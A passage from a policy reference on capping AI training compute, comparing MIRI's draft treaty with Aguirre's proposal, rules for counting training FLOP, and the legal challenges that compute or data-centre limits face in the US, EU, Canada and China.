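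Like a limit in FLOP/s, the quota doesn't loosen as chips improve, but it doesn't directly limit the size of a run. A country could perform a run of 1.6 x 10^26 FLOP in 90 days if it put all 50,000 H100s in one cluster, but only much smaller runs if it spread them over fifty companies. The rule also didn't restrict how much computing capacity the United States and its allies, where most of the largest clusters are, could build.

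The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying, so there is no evidence of how the quotas would have worked.

### Two proposed caps

The most complete text of a cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty led by the United States and China. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, proposes a much looser cap in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). His proposal would limit both the training of models and the speed at which they run.

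| | MIRI's draft | Aguirre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banned training | Over 10^24 FLOP, or over 10^23 for further training of an existing model | Over 10^27 FLOP |
| Lower threshold | Approval of each run over 10^22 FLOP | Registration of each run over 10^25 FLOP |
| Limit on speed | More than 16 H100-equivalents only at monitored sites | 10^20 FLOP/s for running a model |
| Exemptions | Possible for medicine, self-driving vehicles, safety tests and similar uses | None stated for the cap |
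| Enforcement | Inspections, export controls, sanctions and, if those fail, action to disrupt the project | National regulators and controls built into chips, later an international agency |

The two caps differ by a factor of 1,000, although both are meant to prevent superintelligence. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous and that setting the limit too high could be catastrophic. They therefore set their cap below the level at which they would expect danger with 2025 methods, with a margin for better algorithms. Aguirre set his above the compute used for any model that existed when he wrote, in March 2025, to stop the next steps without outlawing current products.

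Aguirre concedes that a cap will probably not prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society unless the cap is quite low. He therefore proposes additional rules for models below the cap. A developer would need approval of a safety plan before training a model that combined high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and would be strictly liable for any harm the model caused, meaning liable even without being at fault. Developers could avoid strict liability by showing that a model was weak, narrow, passive or provably controllable, or that it used at most a tenth of the compute the caps allow.

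MIRI's draft supports its cap on training by limiting unmonitored hardware to 16 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP, so a developer could hardly exceed the cap using unmonitored hardware. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, which few private individuals would spend. The draft also limits memory to 1,280 gigabytes, and it counts chips as one group if they are in the same place, work together or are in servers linked at more than 25 gigabits a second. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would therefore have to move to a monitored site.

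The proposals also differ on whether AI chips are ready to be controlled remotely. Aguirre thinks they already have the security hardware for a first version, in which any cluster above 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a distant "governor" to keep running. Most owners would then not need to be inspected. Scher and colleagues consider remote methods immature and easy to evade while nobody knows where the chips are, and would begin with inspectors on site. If they are right, Aguirre's cap would at first depend largely on developers' own reports.

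Aguirre's first step would be easier to take. The American government would ask companies that operate in the country or use its chips not to start runs above 10^27 FLOP, and would begin talks with other countries while the pause was in force. MIRI's draft needs a treaty first, and Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for one doesn't exist. They propose working towards the treaty in stages, starting with transparency between governments.

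The September 2026 calls to slow down frontier development are less useful to someone drafting a cap. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, sets out three steps, none of them defined by a quantity of compute: independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.

### Which models would exceed the caps

The figures for the first three models come from Scher and colleagues. Meta published the figure for Llama, and Epoch AI estimated those for GPT-4 and Grok 4.

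| Model | Training compute | Multiple of MIRI's cap | Share of Aguirre's cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 x 10^24 | 3 | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 x 10^24 | 4 | 0.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) | 5 x 10^24 | 5 | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 2 x 10^25 | 20 | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 x 10^25 | 38 | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 5 x 10^26 | 500 | 50% |

According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Under their proposed cap, people could keep using these models, because many are freely available and no treaty could recall the copies. But nobody could train an existing model further with more than 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues compare the cap to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits below what the navies already had and led them to scrap dozens of large warships. The AI cap would not require anyone to scrap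 a model, but it would prevent developers from training replacements of similar size.

Every model in the table would be legal under Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP, but the largest runs may soon exceed it. If the largest run up to August 2026 drew about 100 MW, as Poleg estimates, and used chips like those in Abilene, it could have performed roughly 4 x 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Epoch AI found in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate the largest runs would pass the cap within a year, and a developer may already have done so unannounced. The largest clusters have the capacity, since a 90-day run on all of Colossus 2 would use three and a half times the compute the cap allows.

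### Approving runs one at a time

Under MIRI's draft, a government reports every planned run above 10^22 FLOP to the treaty's technical body, along with the training code, the data and an estimate of the total compute. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site must then approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only methods from an approved list. During the run, the technical body can ask for copies of the model, and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

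This would apply to many small projects. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes about 6,900 hours of H100 time at 40% utilisation, which costs around $17,000 at an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour. The run would take 18 days on 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues estimate about a week because they assume almost perfect utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. A university group or a small start-up can afford such a run, so the inspectors could face a long queue of applications. The technical body could shorten the queue by presuming approval for harmless categories, which the draft allows.

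The double veto exists because neither government trusts the other. It would let a Chinese inspector block an American hospital's model, or an American inspector block a Chinese hospital's, for reasons unrelated to safety. Companies would also worry about their secrets. The draft forbids inspectors to take data or storage devices, but an inspector who has read a competitor's training code can remember how it works.

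A single country could run a simpler version. The developer would submit the estimate that the EU already requires, and the authority would approve a specific number of operations. The approval should require the developer to stop at that number, because estimates can be wrong and a developer whose run is nearly finished will press hard for an extension. The cluster's job records would show when the run was nearing the limit, so the developer could apply for more operations before reaching it.

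### Adding up a run

The Commission offers two ways to calculate training compute. One multiplies the number of chips by the time, peak speed and utilisation, which is the conversion used throughout this reference. The other starts from the model:

training compute = 6 x parameters x training tokens

For each parameter and token, training takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) to process the token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Producing text without training takes only the first two. Training compute is therefore about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. This formula holds for models that use all their parameters on every token, but many large models don't. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each of its 14.8 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP if only the parameters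 in use are counted and 6.0 x 10^25 if all of them are. A cap based on this formula should specify that it counts only the parameters used for each token.

The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, and MIRI's draft also counts low-precision operations in full. Under both, a developer who switches to 8-bit arithmetic finishes sooner but is not allowed to perform more operations.

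Deciding which computations belong to the run is harder. The Commission generally counts everything that contributes to the model's capabilities, including the computing used to generate private training data, even for samples the developer throws away, and to train any earlier model whose parameters the new one takes over. It leaves out safety tests, failed experiments, training the separate models that score answers in reinforcement learning, and generating synthetic data that anyone can download.

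Aguirre counts a computation if a different result could have changed the finished model. The causal chain stops only where a human has made a significant change to the input. His rule differs most from the Commission's on distillation, in which a large "teacher" model produces material to train a smaller one. Aguirre includes the compute used to train the teacher, while the Commission includes the compute used to generate the teacher's text but not the compute used to train the teacher.

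Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters, all of them active, partly on text generated by an existing 500-billion-parameter model.

| Step | FLOP | Commission | Aguirre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier training of the teacher on 20 trillion tokens | 6.0 x 10^25 | No | Yes |
| Pre-training the new model on 12 trillion tokens | 7.2 x 10^24 | Yes | Yes |
| Teacher writes 2 trillion tokens | 2.0 x 10^24 | Yes | Yes |
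| Fine-tuning on the best 200 billion of them | 1.2 x 10^23 | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning: attempts totalling 3 trillion tokens | 6.0 x 10^23 | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning: adjustments based on 1 trillion of them | 6.0 x 10^23 | Yes | Yes |
| An abandoned trial run | 1.0 x 10^24 | No | No |
| Total | | 1.1 x 10^25 | 7.1 x 10^25 |

The model's pre-training compute is below the EU's threshold, but the later training stages bring the total just over it. MIRI's draft would forbid the pre-training alone, because it uses seven times the compute allowed by the draft's cap.

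The developer could get back under the EU's threshold by publishing the teacher's 2 trillion tokens. The compute used to generate them would then no longer count, and the total would fall to 8.5 x 10^24. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because nobody can reliably tell it from other public text. That is reasonable for developers who download the data, but not for the one who made it. The Commission also accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a provider could report 9 x 10^24 in good faith when the true figure was 1.1 x 10^25. These gaps matter little for a duty to notify, but under a cap developers would design their runs to exploit them.

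Failed experiments may become a larger gap in the counting rules. The Commission leaves them out of the compute count if they improve the model only through lessons that humans learn, and Aguirre leaves out trial models that humans choose to discard. When software runs the experiments and chooses which model to keep, neither exclusion clearly applies, and a developer that automates its research might have to count most of its compute.

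A cap could define the total as follows:

> Cumulative training compute is the sum of all arithmetic operations, in any number format, used to
>
> (a) set or adjust the model's parameters, including parameters taken from an earlier model;
>
> (b) generate material for that training, whether or not the developer kept or published it; and
>
> (c) train any other model under the developer's control that generated such material.

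As a compromise, part (c) counts the compute used to train a developer's own teacher model, as Aguirre would, but exempts someone who trains a small model on answers from a commercial chatbot. Without this exemption, the chatbot's entire training compute would count toward the small model's total. Two companies could exploit the exemption by teaching each other's models, so the authority would have to treat partners as one developer. At a cap as low as MIRI's, part (c) would also stop developers from using their existing large models to teach new small ones, which may be more than a drafter wants.

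The definition deliberately adds together the compute used in successive stages of training. MIRI's draft applies its limit of 10^23 FLOP to each later training run separately, so a developer could propose several runs of 9 x 10^22 FLOP on the same older model. Inspectors would still have to approve each run and could refuse, but limiting the total would be simpler.

### Does compute measure danger?

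The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, and gives examples of models that might take 10^24 FLOP to train and still only play chess, transcribe speech or predict the weather. It excludes these from the rules for general-purpose models because they can't do a wide range of tasks. The small but dangerous specialised models mentioned in the background section are a worse problem, because they can fall far below any of these thresholds.

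Scher and colleagues agree that a limit on capabilities would be better. But they argue that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas the amount of compute is known in advance. Testing the finished model would come too late if it were already dangerous. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) adds that tests cover only dangers somebody has thought of.

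These replies are good reasons to act before training and to use compute for lack of a better measure. They don't help a drafter decide where to set the limit, and the gap between 10^24 and 10^27 suggests that nobody else knows either. A mistake also has worse consequences under a cap than under a reporting rule. If the EU's threshold catches a harmless model, its provider has to write to the Commission, but a cap would prevent the model from being trained.

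A drafter could reduce such mistakes by letting developers argue for an exception, as the EU does. The Commission accepts evidence in the form of forecasts of test results, based on how performance has improved with scale. But if these forecasts were reliable enough to justify an exception, the law could limit predicted capabilities instead of compute. Exceptions based on a model's subject are safer, because an inspector can check that a weather model's training data covers only weather.

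### Better algorithms

Better algorithms loosen a fixed cap over time, and estimates of how quickly differ. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year. Aguirre cites a slower rate for image recognition, a factor of 2.5 a year, which matches the nine-month doubling given earlier for language models.

| Compute a capability needs | Falling 2.5-fold a year | Falling 3-fold a year |
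| --- | --- | --- |
| Today | 10^27 | 10^27 |
| After one year | 4.0 x 10^26 | 3.3 x 10^26 |
| After three years | 6.4 x 10^25 | 3.7 x 10^25 |
| After five years | 1.0 x 10^25 | 4.1 x 10^24 |

After six to eight years at these rates, a model trained within MIRI's cap would match one that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today. The limit on unmonitored chips would weaken too. Sixteen H100s can perform about 5 x 10^22 FLOP in 90 days. After three years at the faster rate, that much compute could train a model that takes 1.4 x 10^24 FLOP today, which is above the cap.

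The averages include some large jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite. Another such discovery could undermine a cap with little warning. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the measured progress up to 2023 came from changes whose benefit grows with the scale of training, above all the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress has been far slower for small models than the usual estimates imply. If so, a low cap would stay effective for longer than the table suggests, but a high cap might not.

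The obvious remedy is to lower the cap regularly. Aguirre would let the international agency do this. In MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China agree to keep it. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold accordingly when a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed. This depends on developers reporting their results, and they have a reason to hide a discovery if they expect reporting it to lower the cap.

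The EU's experience suggests that updating a compute threshold can be slow. The European Commission's *Recital 111* provides for changes to the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and the Commission can make them without a new law. But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and member governments had asked for one. Tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP within months.

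The EU is under pressure to raise its compute threshold because a growing number of models exceed it. The AI Act aims its strictest duties at the most advanced models of the day, so its threshold should rise as those models use more compute. But a cap meant to keep AI below a fixed level of capability has to fall over time, because better algorithms reach that level with less compute. A law that used one number for both purposes would soon fail at one of them.

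Scher and colleagues doubt that lowering the cap would be enough, because ordinary home computers would eventually be able to train dangerous models. They would therefore also prohibit research into more capable general AI methods. They accept that such a ban is controversial and normally a bad idea, but argue that it would affect few people, since only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to do this research. The ban makes the proposal more consistent, but it also restricts what scientists may study, and it would be harder to enforce because ideas are much easier to hide than computing clusters.

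### Capability added after training

Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer. A reasoning model writes out long chains of intermediate steps before it replies, and a developer can run many copies on one problem and pick the best result. Neither method changes the model's parameters, so neither counts as training under any of the rules above. MIRI's draft explicitly leaves out methods such as better prompts.

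The objection is weaker for the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason this way. This training adjusts the model's parameters, and both the Commission's rule and the sample definition count the compute used to generate the model's attempts as well as the compute used to make the adjustments. Neither counts the extra compute the trained model uses for each answer.

Scher and colleagues reply that a cap should come early enough that no existing model is dangerous however long it runs. If one already is, they say, governments would also have to control inference, which would be more intrusive. They see reasoning models as an early sign that large training runs may matter less in future. Their draft gives inspectors access to the chips that run models, because those chips are at the same monitored sites, but the numerical caps apply only to training.

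Aguirre limits inference directly. His cap of 10^27 FLOP covers all the compute that goes into an output, including the inference that produces it, and his second limit, 10^20 FLOP/s, restricts how fast a system can run. That speed equals the peak performance of 100,000 H100s, and at that speed the 100-billion-parameter model in the example above could in theory produce 500 million tokens a second. The speed limit would restrain only enormous systems, and a slower system could still do a great deal of harm.

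It is also unclear what the speed limit measures. Aguirre defines speed as the computation used to produce the next output divided by the time since the last one. Under this definition, a chatbot company could count each customer's conversation separately and never come near the limit. His rule of thumb instead uses the speed of the whole cluster that runs the model, so a popular service could exceed 10^20 FLOP/s by having many users. To restrict one very powerful system without restricting a busy one, a drafter would have to limit the number of chips that may work together on a single task.

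## Legal authority and challenges in court

Most of the instruments described so far rely on powers that legislatures granted for other purposes, usually to save energy, protect the environment or keep the grid stable. If a government uses such a power to slow AI development, an affected developer will probably ask a court whether the power covers that use.

### The rule against improper purposes

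In most legal systems, a public authority may use a power only for the purposes for which the legislature granted it. The classic Canadian case is *Roncarelli v. Duplessis* (1959). Frank Roncarelli, a Montreal restaurant owner, had posted bail for several hundred Jehovah's Witnesses arrested for distributing religious literature. Quebec's premier had the liquor commission cancel his liquor licence. The statute let the commission cancel licences "at its discretion", but the Supreme Court of Canada held that the commission could not use this power to punish someone for a matter unrelated to selling alcohol. In Britain, the House of Lords held in *Padfield* (1968) that a minister must use a discretionary power to promote the policy and objects of the Act that grants it.

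EU law calls the same fault a misuse of powers. In *Fedesa* (1990), a case about a ban on hormones in livestock farming, the European Court of Justice required objective, relevant and consistent evidence that the sole or main purpose of a measure was something other than its stated aim. An EU energy rule would therefore survive this challenge even if lawmakers also hoped to slow AI, as long as saving energy was their main purpose.

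American federal law reaches similar results through the rule against arbitrary decisions. Under *State Farm* (1983), an agency acts unlawfully if it relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because the official reason for it, enforcing voting rights, was contrived. The Court accepted that officials may also have unstated political motives if the stated reason is genuine. State agencies must follow their own state's version of these rules.

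A court looks first at the reasons the authority gave, then at whether the evidence supports them. European courts also apply a proportionality test: the measure must be suitable for its aim, no less burdensome measure would work as well, and the burden must not be excessive. *Fedesa* gives lawmakers considerable discretion, since the Court would annul their choice only if it was manifestly inappropriate. Even so, a limit on training is hard to justify as a way to save energy, because inference on the same chips can use just as much. If the aim is to reduce the risks of new models, a limit on all data centres is broader than necessary.

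### Conifex's challenge to British Columbia's mining pause

*Conifex Timber Inc. v. British Columbia (Lieutenant Governor in Council)* (2025), decided by the Court of Appeal for British Columbia, is the most useful decided case on withholding electricity from computing. Conifex, a forestry and power company, planned two computing sites of 150 MW each, at first for cryptocurrency mining and later for AI. In December 2022 the provincial cabinet directed the utilities commission to suspend BC Hydro's duty to serve new miners for 18 months. BC Hydro, the public utility, then removed both sites from its connection queue. Conifex sued and lost in February 2024, then lost its appeal in March 2025.

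Its main argument was that utilities may not discriminate unduly between customers, and old precedents supported it. In 1907 the Supreme Court of Canada rejected a by-law that set higher water rates for distilleries than for other businesses. In 1951 an Ontario court stopped a city that wanted to cut off a rendering plant's water over public complaints about the plant's emissions. The statute allowed disconnection only for unpaid bills. A government would be acting much like that city if it refused electricity to an AI developer because it feared the developer's models.

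The appeal court distinguished these cases because none of them involved a justification based on cost or consumption. Miners run almost constantly, and Conifex's two sites would have used about 2.5 million MWh a year, whereas no existing BC Hydro customer site used more than 1 million. The pending mining requests together would have needed about 16 million MWh, as much as 1.5 million homes use. BC Hydro had not planned for this demand, which could have raised everyone's rates. The cabinet could therefore reasonably treat miners as a separate class based on how they used electricity.

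The court also accepted that, even if the pause did discriminate, the cabinet could act on policy considerations that the commission could not, as long as the order did not contradict the objectives of the utilities law. It read those objectives broadly, to include meeting present and future energy needs in line with the government's energy policy. The court presumed that the order was valid, required Conifex to show otherwise, and declined to judge whether the policy was wise.

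This reasoning helps a government that pauses AI connections because power is short, even if some ministers also worry about AI. It would less clearly protect a pause with no energy rationale, because the cabinet's reasons in *Conifex* all concerned electricity. The trial judge also thought that a complete moratorium, unlike a pause, would need legislation. In May 2024 the legislature gave the cabinet an express power over electricity for miners, and in June the cabinet used it to withhold service for another 18 months.

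By then Conifex had told BC Hydro that it would use the sites for AI instead, with no change to its connection requests. The appeal court left the utilities commission to decide whether the projects could regain their places in the queue. AI data centres also draw large amounts of power around the clock, so similar evidence could probably justify a pause on connecting them.

However, that evidence would not justify singling out training. Training may differ from inference because the chips in a training run calculate and wait in step, so the site's power draw can swing sharply, while the draw from inference for many users is usually smoother. A utility that measured such swings and showed that they endangered the grid would have an electrical reason to treat training differently. The developer could reply that batteries would solve the problem at less cost than a refusal.

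### Administrative discretion in China

Chinese law also allows courts to annul an official decision for abuse of power, but the Administrative Litigation Law does not let a firm sue over a generally applicable regulation or rule, such as the industrial catalogue. The joint notice of September 2021 ranks lower, so the owner of a closed mine could ask a court to examine the notice as part of a suit over the closure. If the court found the notice unlawful, it could refuse to rely on it and suggest that the agencies amend it, but could not annul it.

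Chinese courts supported the campaign against cryptocurrency mining by voiding mining contracts. Courts would therefore be much less likely to block a Chinese agency that listed large training runs for elimination than an American or European agency that did the same.

### American suits against data centre pauses

Local governments have adopted most of the American pauses. Arnold & Porter's *Fast-Tracked but Not Frictionless* (2026) cites a tracker that counted 80 new local pauses in June 2026, compared with 59 in all of 2025. Developers have sued over several local pauses. No court had ruled on the merits by mid-August, but some results have come since.

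Imperial County, California, suspended data centre projects under an emergency measure that required a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare. According to KPBS's *Judge poised to strike down Imperial County's data center moratorium* (2026), a judge tentatively found in August that the county had identified only "concerns" and possible conflicts with rules it was still studying. An emergency power with this wording would be poorly suited to limiting AI training compute if the government's case rested on what future models might do.

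Other developers invoke vested rights, the principle that a government may not withdraw permission after an owner has relied on it. In North Carolina, a developer told the court that it had spent $11 million on a 750 MW project on land zoned for heavy industry before Chatham County adopted a one-year pause (North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026)). A state judge ruled for the developer in September. *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From One-Year Ban* (Beck, 2026) describes the ruling both as an exemption for the developer and as a rejection of the pause, so it is unclear whether the pause still applies to other projects.

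Prologis makes a similar claim in Trenton, Ohio, where about 80% of voters approved a ban on data centres above 25 MW on 3 November. WVXU's *Developer sues Trenton over voter-approved data center ban* (2026) reports that the company had already received building permits and says it has spent more than $42 million. Prologis sued in federal court nine days after the vote, and the case is pending.

Many pauses last only a year, so whether one stays in force during a lawsuit can matter as much as the final judgment. On 9 November a Missouri judge refused to suspend Springfield's pause because the developer had not shown irreparable harm. A month earlier, plaintiffs in nearby Benton County had won an injunction against a similar measure (KSMU's *Injunction denied in Springfield data center moratorium case* (2026)).

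Some suits over data center moratoriums may fail before a court considers the moratorium itself. A federal judge in Tennessee dismissed one in October, partly because the developer had been inconsistent about which property interest it was claiming, as Monterose reports in *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit* (2026). The developer may file again. In *Mich. City Says Data Center Moratorium Suit Is Premature* (Goldberg, 2026), a Michigan city argues that a one-year moratorium is not a final land-use decision, so a court has nothing to review. If judges accept this, a short moratorium could expire before anyone can challenge it.

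In May, Hill County, Texas, adopted a one-year pause on data centers by three votes to two. A company with rights to buy 800 acres sued in federal court, and the county replaced the pause with a new approval process before any judgment. K&L Gates writes in *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Texas County Repeals Blanket Pause on Data Center* (2026) that the repeal appears to confirm that Texas counties lack broad authority to halt projects. The small county may also have wanted to avoid paying for a long lawsuit.

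No one had sued over New York's statewide pause when the law firm Thompson Hine published *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers*. The firm considered challenges likely over vested rights, contracts, pending applications and the governor's authority. Governor Hochul has said that 30 applications were pending, so there are many possible plaintiffs (WXXI News).

### Federal preemption of state AI laws

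A valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law, and a regulation can too if Congress has authorised an agency to make it. A presidential order cannot do this alone, but the executive branch can sue states or withhold money from them.

President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain broadband funds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also called for a federal law that would preempt state AI laws but exempt state laws on data centres. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* relays a warning from the Center for American Progress, a think tank, that the order's funding provision has no such exemption. A state could therefore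 keep its data centre pause but lose broadband funds if federal officials classed the pause as an AI law.

In October 2026 the Justice Department merged the task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over its staff and open matters (ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*). The new body has a wider remit. It deals mostly with criminal misuse of AI but also coordinates the department's own civil lawsuits on AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

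The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, has asked for comments on a proposed policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's AI Act as preempted where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. The courts have not settled the matter. Colorado replaced its Act in May 2026, before any judge had ruled on challenges by the Justice Department and xAI.

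A federal statute would be much harder for a state to resist. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a June 2026 draft that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models." A state cap on training runs would fit that description.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would bar only new state obligations on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. A simple cap on training compute seems to fall outside those areas, though a licence that required audits might not. In November Trahan proposed letting states keep laws more protective than the federal one. There is a good argument that a cap would qualify, but the proposal leaves open who decides. The bill goes to a Democratic House in January, so its wording may change again.

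### Agencies without clear authority

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use the Clean Air Act to make the power industry shift from coal to other sources. A decision of such economic and political significance required clear authorisation from Congress. A federal agency that used the same Act to limit the size of AI models would have an even weaker case, because nothing in the Act concerns AI. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), courts also no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

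These precedents bind federal agencies, but state agencies face comparable limits. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down smoking restrictions that a public health council had adopted. The council had weighed health against business interests on its own, on a question the legislature had repeatedly failed to settle. An environmental department that weighed the benefits of AI against its dangers could face the same criticism. The obvious remedy is a statute that expressly grants the power, as in British Columbia.

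### Compensation claims by developers

The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when government takes private property, and a regulation can amount to a taking. The suit against Hill County included two versions of this claim. One applies when a rule removes all economically beneficial use of land. For the other, from *Penn Central* (1978), courts weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable investment expectations and the character of the government's action.

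A temporary pause rarely counts as an automatic taking of property. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, though it suggested special scepticism towards pauses of more than a year. A ban on training also leaves the owner with valuable uses, because the same building and chips can serve inference customers. A claim under the *Penn Central* test would be the more realistic threat, and the outcome would depend on how much value the owner lost.

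The timing of a limit affects how much money is at stake. The developers in North Carolina and Ohio had spent tens of millions of dollars at most, while the H100s for a 100 MW site cost about $2.5 billion. A limit announced before developers buy their chips would face smaller claims. A transition period would also weaken claims over existing clusters.

### Interstate commerce and free speech

States may not discriminate against businesses from other states or burden interstate commerce out of proportion to the local benefit. A limit on clusters within a state's borders is fairly safe if it treats all operators alike, but reserving computing for local firms would invite a challenge. A rule on selling models trained elsewhere is at greater legal risk. *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) would help defend it, because the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from closely confined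 pigs even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

A developer might also argue that training a model is a step in producing speech. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code. But under *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the government may restrict conduct that includes some expression if the restriction serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and limits no more speech than necessary. A limit set in megawatts or FLOP has a good chance of passing this test because it applies regardless of the model's subject matter.

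Exceptions for subjects such as weather or medicine would make the limits harder to defend, since a developer could argue that the state was favouring some content over others. MIRI's proposed ban on research into better AI methods would be far more vulnerable, because it could directly restrict what scientists publish. Arnold & Porter found at least one free-speech claim in the data centre suits, but it alleges that city officials retaliated against a developer and does not concern AI models.

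### Right-to-compute laws and bans on local limits

In April 2025 Montana became the first state to protect computing by statute. The law requires government restrictions on privately owning or lawfully using computational resources to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*. It defines computational resources broadly enough to include whole data centres.

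This resembles the strictest test that American courts apply to restrictions on constitutional rights. A pause on all large data centres to protect the grid might fail it, because the state could instead require developers to supply their own power. To justify a limit on training, the state would need evidence that large runs are dangerous and that lighter rules, such as testing, would not be enough. However, Montana's law is an ordinary statute, so it restrains agencies and local governments more than the legislature, which can depart from it in a later law.

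A Gizmodo article published after the December 2025 order named no state except Montana that had enacted such a law. Bills were under consideration in New Hampshire, Ohio and South Dakota, and one in Idaho had failed in committee. Montana's law is nearly identical to a model bill by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts laws for states to copy.

Some states protect data centres more directly by overriding local governments. West Virginia bars counties and municipalities from limiting the creation of data centres "in any way", and The Regulatory Review reports that several other states have also curbed local powers. These laws would not stop the states themselves from setting limits.

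### One 50 MW limit by two legal routes

To prevent new AI training clusters that can draw more than 50 MW, a US state could have its environmental department refuse them permits, or it could pass a statute that forbids them because of the risks of AI. The ratings below are rough judgments based on the cases and bills above.

| Challenge | Environmental permit rule | Statute naming AI risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
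| Improper purpose or lack of authority | Serious | Slight |
| Federal preemption | Slight at present | Serious if Congress restricts state laws on AI development |
| Compensation and vested rights | Moderate for projects under way | Moderate, or serious if existing clusters must stop |
| Interstate commerce | Slight | Slight |
| Free speech | Slight | Moderate |
| Right-to-compute law, if the state has one | Serious | Slight, since a later statute can override it |

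To defend the permit rule, the department would need measurements of emissions, water use and electrical load from large clusters, forecasts of how many would be built, a reason for the 50 MW threshold, and a study of alternatives. The rule is weakest where it singles out training, because a developer would ask why a 60 MW training site should be barred from getting a permit when a 60 MW inference site with the same generators is not. Unless the department could answer from its own data, the safest course would be to cover all large data centres.

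New York's Executive Order 62 does much the same, although National Law Review's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* notes that the order's stated rationale is to keep the cost of grid upgrades off ordinary customers' bills. A developer could object that this cost is a matter for the utility regulator, not for environmental permitting.

A developer would also use officials' public statements as evidence. If the head of the department said that the rule would slow down dangerous AI, the developer would quote this to show that the environmental reasons were a pretext. Legislators who vote for an AI-risk statute can say the same thing freely because it is the statute's declared purpose.

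The federal moratorium bill offers one model for such a declaration. Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation* quotes its stated aim of legislation that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". A state statute could be more specific:

> The legislature finds that (a) models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, including in ways that endanger the public; (b) no available test reliably predicts those capabilities before training; and (c) the electrical capacity of a cluster limits how fast its operator can train a model. The purpose of this Act is to reduce the danger described in (a). The Act applies regardless of the views or subjects in a model's output.

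The record behind these findings should include studies of how capabilities grow with training compute, evidence of harm or near misses, testimony from developers, and an explanation of why reporting and testing are not enough. Finding (c) is the easiest to attack because the limit would forbid a 60 MW cluster of H100s but allow a 50 MW cluster of Rubins that, by NVIDIA's power figure for Rubin, is about twice as fast. The sample definition's threshold in FLOP/s would be easier to defend.

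If Congress passed the same statute, preemption and the limits on state interference with interstate commerce would no longer be obstacles, and Montana's law could not block it. Developers could still bring free-speech and compensation claims.

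## Detecting breaches and measuring what a restriction achieved

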